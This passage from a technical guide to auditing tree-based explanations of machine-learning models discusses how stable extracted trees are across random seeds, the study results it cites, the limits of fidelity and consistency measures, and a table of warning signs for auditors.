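A path may depend on the random samples that the program drew. Running the program again with a different random seed tests whether it does. Reusing the same seed keeps explanations consistent with one another but hides this variation.

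Zhou and colleagues trained one random forest on each of eight datasets and extracted a six-layer tree from each forest 100 times. With a single sample nine times the size of the training data, they got 100 different trees on five of the datasets. They then drew as many as 500,000 points at each node, stopping once they were confident that a new sample would lead to the same test.

| Dataset | Different trees, single sample | Different trees, up to 500,000 samples per node | Runs giving the most common tree, larger samples |
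|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| White wine | 100 | 25 | 30 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

The larger samples made the trees more stable but not noticeably better at matching the forest, so high fidelity is no evidence that building a tree again would produce the same one.

Small uncertainties at each node add up. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if each of 31 tests has a 95% chance of recurring, the whole tree recurs in only about 20% of runs. By the same arithmetic, a path with five tests recurs in 77% of runs, so one path can be fairly stable even when the full tree isn't. More samples help only if one test is actually better than the others, and in the card-payment model neither of the two country tests is better than the other.

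The similarity of repeated trees also depends on the extraction method. Using ten times as many samples per node made Bastani and colleagues' diabetes trees noticeably more alike, but with Breiman and Shang's older method it raised the share of matching tests only from 22% to 25%. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) found that pruning made repeated trees much more stable.

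Trees can look different and still group inputs in the same way. *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (2023) compares trees with the Rand index, the share of input pairs that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. The two exact trees for the payment model, one starting with each country, form the same four groups, so their Rand index is 1. The paper uses the index only for trees with the same number of leaves, which may leave few to compare. Over 100 simulations with fresh data and the same settings, one method's trees had from 2 to 14 leaves.

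If two runs give different paths, both may be correct. Loan applicant 111, for example, has three certificates, each consisting of two passed checks. It would therefore be misleading to present one path as the model's only reason. Features that recur in, say, nine of ten runs are a safer basis for a general statement.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that an explanation is accurate. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, LIME's weighted sums for California house prices were almost identical from run to run, with a similarity of 0.999, but their local fidelity was only 0.30.

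### Artificial inputs

All these estimates assume that the model behaves the same way on the investigator's inputs as on real ones. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) warns that a neural network can behave in uncontrolled ways on inputs unlike its training data. An auditor also has to consider whether the owner would benefit if the model behaved better when tested than in use.

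An auditor can compare a path's precision on generated inputs with its precision on real records that satisfy it. If the output stays the same for 98% of generated inputs but for only 80 of 100 real records, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor can also query the model on past cases and compare its outputs with the decisions people received. A mismatch may only mean that the owner has updated the model, so the auditor needs to know which version made each decision.

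### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A precision figure comes without a sample size or distribution | The program reported an estimate from its own search | Estimate it again with at least 738 new samples from a stated distribution |
| Someone claims 100% precision after sampling | The samples contained no exceptions | State an upper limit on the error, or ask the owner for a solver check |
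| The path applies to very few inputs | It contains many tests or rare values | Use it only for the instance it explains, and request more of the tree for general claims |
| Changing a listed feature never changes the output | The search added the feature by chance | Remove it and estimate precision again |
| A feature's effect reverses further down the tree | Features are correlated, or the model treats subgroups differently | Compute the layers below and report each subgroup separately |
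| Precision differs between uniform and realistic inputs | Redrawing features independently creates impossible inputs or breaks correlations | Use matching records or conditional sampling, and report both figures |
| A new seed gives a path with different features | Several tests are almost equally good, or the samples are too small | Draw more samples per node, prune the tree, and report the features that recur |
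| Repeated runs agree, but fidelity is low | The surrogate is too simple for the model | Try a more flexible surrogate, or test the claim by querying the model |
| Outputs on generated inputs differ from those on real records | The model is extrapolating, or treats artificial inputs differently | Rely on real records and compare outputs with past decisions |
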